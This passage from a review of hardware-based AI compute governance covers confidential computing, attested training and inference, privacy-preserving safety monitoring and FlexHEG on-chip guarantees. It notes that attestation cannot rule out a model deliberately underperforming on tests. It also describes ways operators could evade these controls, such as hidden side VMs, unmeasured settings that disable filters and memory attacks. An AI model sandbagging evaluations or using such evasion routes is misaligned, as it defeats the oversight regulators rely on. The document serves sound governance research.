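The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, storing each parameter in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

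| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times a CPU's and 21.7 times a GPU's. But the prices in the table show that 21.7 is the ratio of a plain CPU's cost to a GPU's, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Very little of this comes from the protection, which slowed the model by only 10%. The rest comes from renting a larger machine to hold the enclave and from using a CPU, which is poorly suited to running a language model. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential computing on a GPU to cost about five times the normal amount. Later measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest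 that this estimate is too high.

The shrunken model is a more lasting problem. It scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit version, partly because the two set-ups used different context lengths. A safety score for the shrunken version is therefore imperfect evidence about the full one. Attestation also cannot show that the test was good or that the model did not deliberately underperform.

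### Attesting how a model was made

A regulator may also want to know how a developer trained a model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built *PAL\*M*, a system that attests training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing and answering. For each operation, software inside an Intel TDX virtual machine hashes the inputs, runs the operation with an Nvidia H100 and hashes the outputs. The signed report covers all the hashes and evidence about the GPU. A developer could use one report to show that it made model B by fine-tuning model A on a particular dataset, and another to show that model B gave a particular answer. The verifier sees only hashes, so it needs a trusted source to match hashes to datasets.

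Training data posed the hardest problem. A large dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the host could change a record after the software had hashed it. Training programs also read the records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the training program uses it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

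In a small example, the prime is 101 and three records have hashes of 12, 30 and 7. Multiplying 12 by 30 gives 360, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 101. Multiplying 57 by 7 gives 399, which leaves 96. The result is the same in another order, since 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 × 30 = 2,520, which also leaves 96. If the host replaces the second record with one whose hash is 31, the result is 79. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits. It also includes each record's position in its hash, so the host cannot supply record 9 in place of record 4 unnoticed.

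The overhead depends on how much work each hash covers. Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took roughly 2% longer or less. For a single prompt to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, which the paper reports as 66% overhead because it divides the extra time by the longer time. For a session of 50 prompts, it rose from 227 to 256 seconds. In both cases, almost all the extra time was spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model once, so hashing would add little time per prompt in a busy service. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

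The researchers used a program that checks security protocols mathematically and found no way to forge a report. Their proof assumes that the hardware works and does not cover physical attacks. The system does not yet support training spread over many machines, which every frontier model needs, and it covers only the runs that a developer chooses to put through it.

### Safety checks that nobody can skip

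*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes enforcing safety rules on private chats without reading them. The author wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty limiting AI training, but the paper does not represent the institute's position. Nobody has built a prototype, so there are no results or costs to report.

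1. The provider's software passes every prompt and answer through safety classifiers inside the TEE.
2. Anything a classifier flags goes to another private AI system, which makes the moderation decision under its own published policy.
3. The software records the computing used for each request and regularly adds a summary to a transparency log.
4. An auditor requests attestation from each machine, as a customer would, and confirms that it runs this exact software.

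The auditor therefore reads code instead of conversations. The same software could require proof of a user's age from an outside checker without receiving the user's identity. Gloria Z argues that companies already have commercial reasons to build most of this, and that a regulator could add its checklist to theirs. The argument is persuasive for attestation itself, which Tinfoil, Apple and others run today, but weaker for security against a hostile state, because few customers will pay for that.

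Small omissions from the measurement could undo the design. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's private AI system, found that the system's measurement could miss settings that change what the software does. An operator might use such a setting to turn off a filter while every attestation still passed.

The larger gap is that an attestation covers one virtual machine, not the whole chip or server. The operator could start another virtual machine beside the approved one and run a different model there without any filter. Gloria Z estimates that hiding 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would give 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, the hidden computation would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

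Auditors could make undeclared computing harder to hide. They could demand, without warning, a calculation that a GPU could finish in time only if it already held the approved model's weights in memory. They could also rerun a random sample of the declared work, or compare the declarations with the site's power use and network traffic. Nobody has yet combined these methods into a reliable upper limit on how much computing a working data centre could hide.

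### What a regulator needs and the services lack

**Evidence about every relevant chip.** A customer needs evidence only about the machine that handles its own data, but a regulator also needs to know about machines that nobody offered for inspection. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two start-ups' approaches, Lucid Computing's software inside TEEs and Amodo Design's reruns of sampled work, and notes that neither would catch training in a hidden data centre. Other evidence has to fill that gap, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists options including chip registries, satellite images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Each has weaknesses, such as forged records or disguised sites, but a cheat would have to defeat several of these sources at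 once.

**Resistance to a state that owns the machines.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and to leave evidence of tampering when a state attacks. The paper notes that even a state could not afford to dismantle and edit thousands of chips one by one. Attacks on memory connections are much cheaper, which weakens that reassurance. If each server took 15 minutes, the highest published estimate, one technician could attack 1,000 servers in 250 hours. Inspectors might still detect the tampering if they sealed the servers and returned to check the seals.

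**A root of trust that rivals accept.** Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so an agreement between the United States and China that relied on their keys would require China to trust companies under American law. China has already alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. Gloria Z considers this the hardest problem, since whoever holds a chipmaker's certifying key can produce valid reports without a chip. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let both countries inspect the circuits, but the countries would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design.

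*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by researchers from China and Western countries, argues that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. The joint authorship is a modest sign that the subject is open for discussion, but it does not settle whose hardware to trust.

The services in this market attest inference, but PAL\*M shows that a training run on one GPU can be attested too. Confidential computing is no longer limited to single chips, since newer Nvidia systems protect eight GPUs or a whole rack. But a frontier training run uses many racks, and traffic between confidential servers is slow.

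Ansari's later paper on inference points out that the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations counts only training, although a model can also become more capable by using more computing on each answer. The paper estimates that attested inference is two to three years from wide use. It attributes the delay more to product decisions than to missing technology, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference in the material it surveyed in May 2026.

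Apple's phones can withhold data from a server that fails attestation, and a model's owner can withhold the key. A regulator has nothing similar to withhold from a developer that trains its own model on its own chips. To enforce its rules, the regulator would need a law, or chips that stop working without permission.

### The gap between need and readiness

Ansari sorts twenty hardware-related mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each by how close it is to being used. Some fall into more than one group because a simple version exists but a strong one does not.

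| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, legal duties to report large training runs |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks in software, attestation built on commercial TEEs |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, TEE evidence strong enough for regulators, hardware off-switches |
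| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments sign, limits on chip networking built into chips |

The paper then covers which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. A domestic regulator can do a lot with billing records, identity checks and reporting duties, because it has legal power over the companies. The mechanisms listed for a treaty are mainly on-chip counting, proof of training, tamper-proof verification hardware and off-switches, which all still need research. The main exception is physical inspection, which could start today.

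Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some of that work predates Nvidia's newer chips. Accounting for those chips does not change the conclusion, because better confidential computing does not provide an operation counter, an off-switch or a trusted factory.

On-chip mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, so a project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. New hardware can be imposed because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036. Training methods that need less computing, or that spread it across machines linked by ordinary internet connections, would also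 weaken any rule based on counting operations.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let those data centres switch back on for permitted work. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that slowing AI would be wise, but their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges the US government to speed up development of such tools. Building the tools first is sensible, since they take years to develop and a decision to negotiate could come suddenly.

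### Adding a guard to the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most complete set of additions, called FlexHEG. The design surrounds an AI chip and its memory with a tamper-proof enclosure. A separate guarantee processor inside the enclosure sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect every instruction and piece of data that passes. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

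Guarantee processors could exchange signed messages so that thousands of devices jointly certify a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train" without revealing the exact number. The owner could use the device only to prove such claims, or the device could enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that lacks an approved safety test. It could also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

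Counting operations is the simplest of these functions, and Ansari compares three ways to build it.

- **Many small locks.** A designer scatters thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this leaves too little room for defences against side channels and voltage tricks.
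- **One guarded processor.** The FlexHEG design concentrates its defences in one place, but one successful attack defeats them all. Nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip to pass all traffic through the guard.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations for engineers who tune software. Reusing those counters is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because firmware can reach them.

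The existing counters also create a privacy problem, which is why Nvidia closes them in confidential mode. A regulator's meter would have to count accurately without showing the machine's owner what the GPU is doing.

Suppose a rule requires approval for any run above 10^25 operations. A run of that size, spread evenly over 10,000 chips, needs 10^21 operations from each. A chip licensed for that many operations and performing 10^15 a second would stop after 11.6 days until it received a new licence. The chip's count isn't enough to tell whether those operations went into one large model or ten small ones. The chips would have to share records of the job they are working on, which is why FlexHEG needs signed messages between devices.

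Developers could build on existing technology. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider changing the chip itself, adding parts to existing hardware, changing firmware, and using a server's network card as the guard. Petrie and colleagues imagine an early version that combines today's confidential computing with such a card and relies on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. Export rules might then require it in some countries. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may be less secure and strong physical protection could take years. Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured the small locks or the guarded processor, or tested them against physical attack.

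Even perfect hardware would not reveal a user's intent, because a model that searches a program for security flaws performs the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Private inference and the detection of misuse

AI companies partly rely on reading conversations to catch people who use models for fraud, hacking or weapons. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to Ansari, and Google's Vertex AI keeps them for up to 90. A service that cannot see its customers' prompts cannot catch misuse this way.

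Gloria Z replies that privacy versus safety is partly a false choice, because software inside the TEE can do the checking. Tinfoil's chat app already reports policy breaches without sending the text. This argument holds for content that a classifier can recognise in a single conversation, but it is less convincing in two other cases.

Rare offences are hard to detect without many false flags. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A company that could read the text would dismiss the false ones by hand, but in a private system another model has to do so. If that model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 correct flags and 10 false ones would remain. The real result would be worse because two classifiers will tend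 to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, such as chemistry homework. Somebody also has to decide whether 100 flags justify opening any conversation.

The second is misuse spread over many accounts, each of which is used to ask an innocent-looking part of the question. Catching it requires linking conversations, which Apple's system is designed to prevent its operator from doing. A provider could let a TEE compare conversations across accounts, but it would have to keep users' data for longer, which is a risk if the software has a flaw.

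Attestation checks don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Rules that heavily burden private services might also push the worst users to run models this way.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Hardware that reports what every chip does could be used to watch researchers, companies or dissidents. Ansari collects several forms of this objection: corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse a chip registry, large AI companies could shape the rules to shut out rivals, and countries that import chips would depend on the few states able to switch those chips off.

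Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse. They argue that hardware that only verifies claims gives a state no new power to coerce, and that determined states can already watch their citizens in other ways. If the hardware also enforces rules, they say the system could require several major states to approve each rule, so that no single government could use it for its own ends. They add that governments would agree to such a regime only if they came to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some kind of oversight anyway.

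Whether the first reply holds depends on who controls the firmware updates. A device that must install new firmware every three months could verify claims this year and enforce rules next year. Petrie and colleagues include irrevocably allowed workloads among their possible basic rules. Such a rule would protect some uses from later changes if the hardware could not be overridden. The protection in the second reply covers states with a vote but does little for a small importing country, or for a citizen whose government agrees with the others. Publishing the firmware and its signers in a transparency log would at least let outsiders see a change before it took effect.

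States also fear exposing secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty that followed left out underground tests. The article predicts the same trade-off with AI, where stronger assurance can reveal more about a rival's work. A signed statement that a run stayed below a limit reveals far less than an inspector with access to the servers would learn, but it would persuade a rival only if both sides trusted the chip that signed it.
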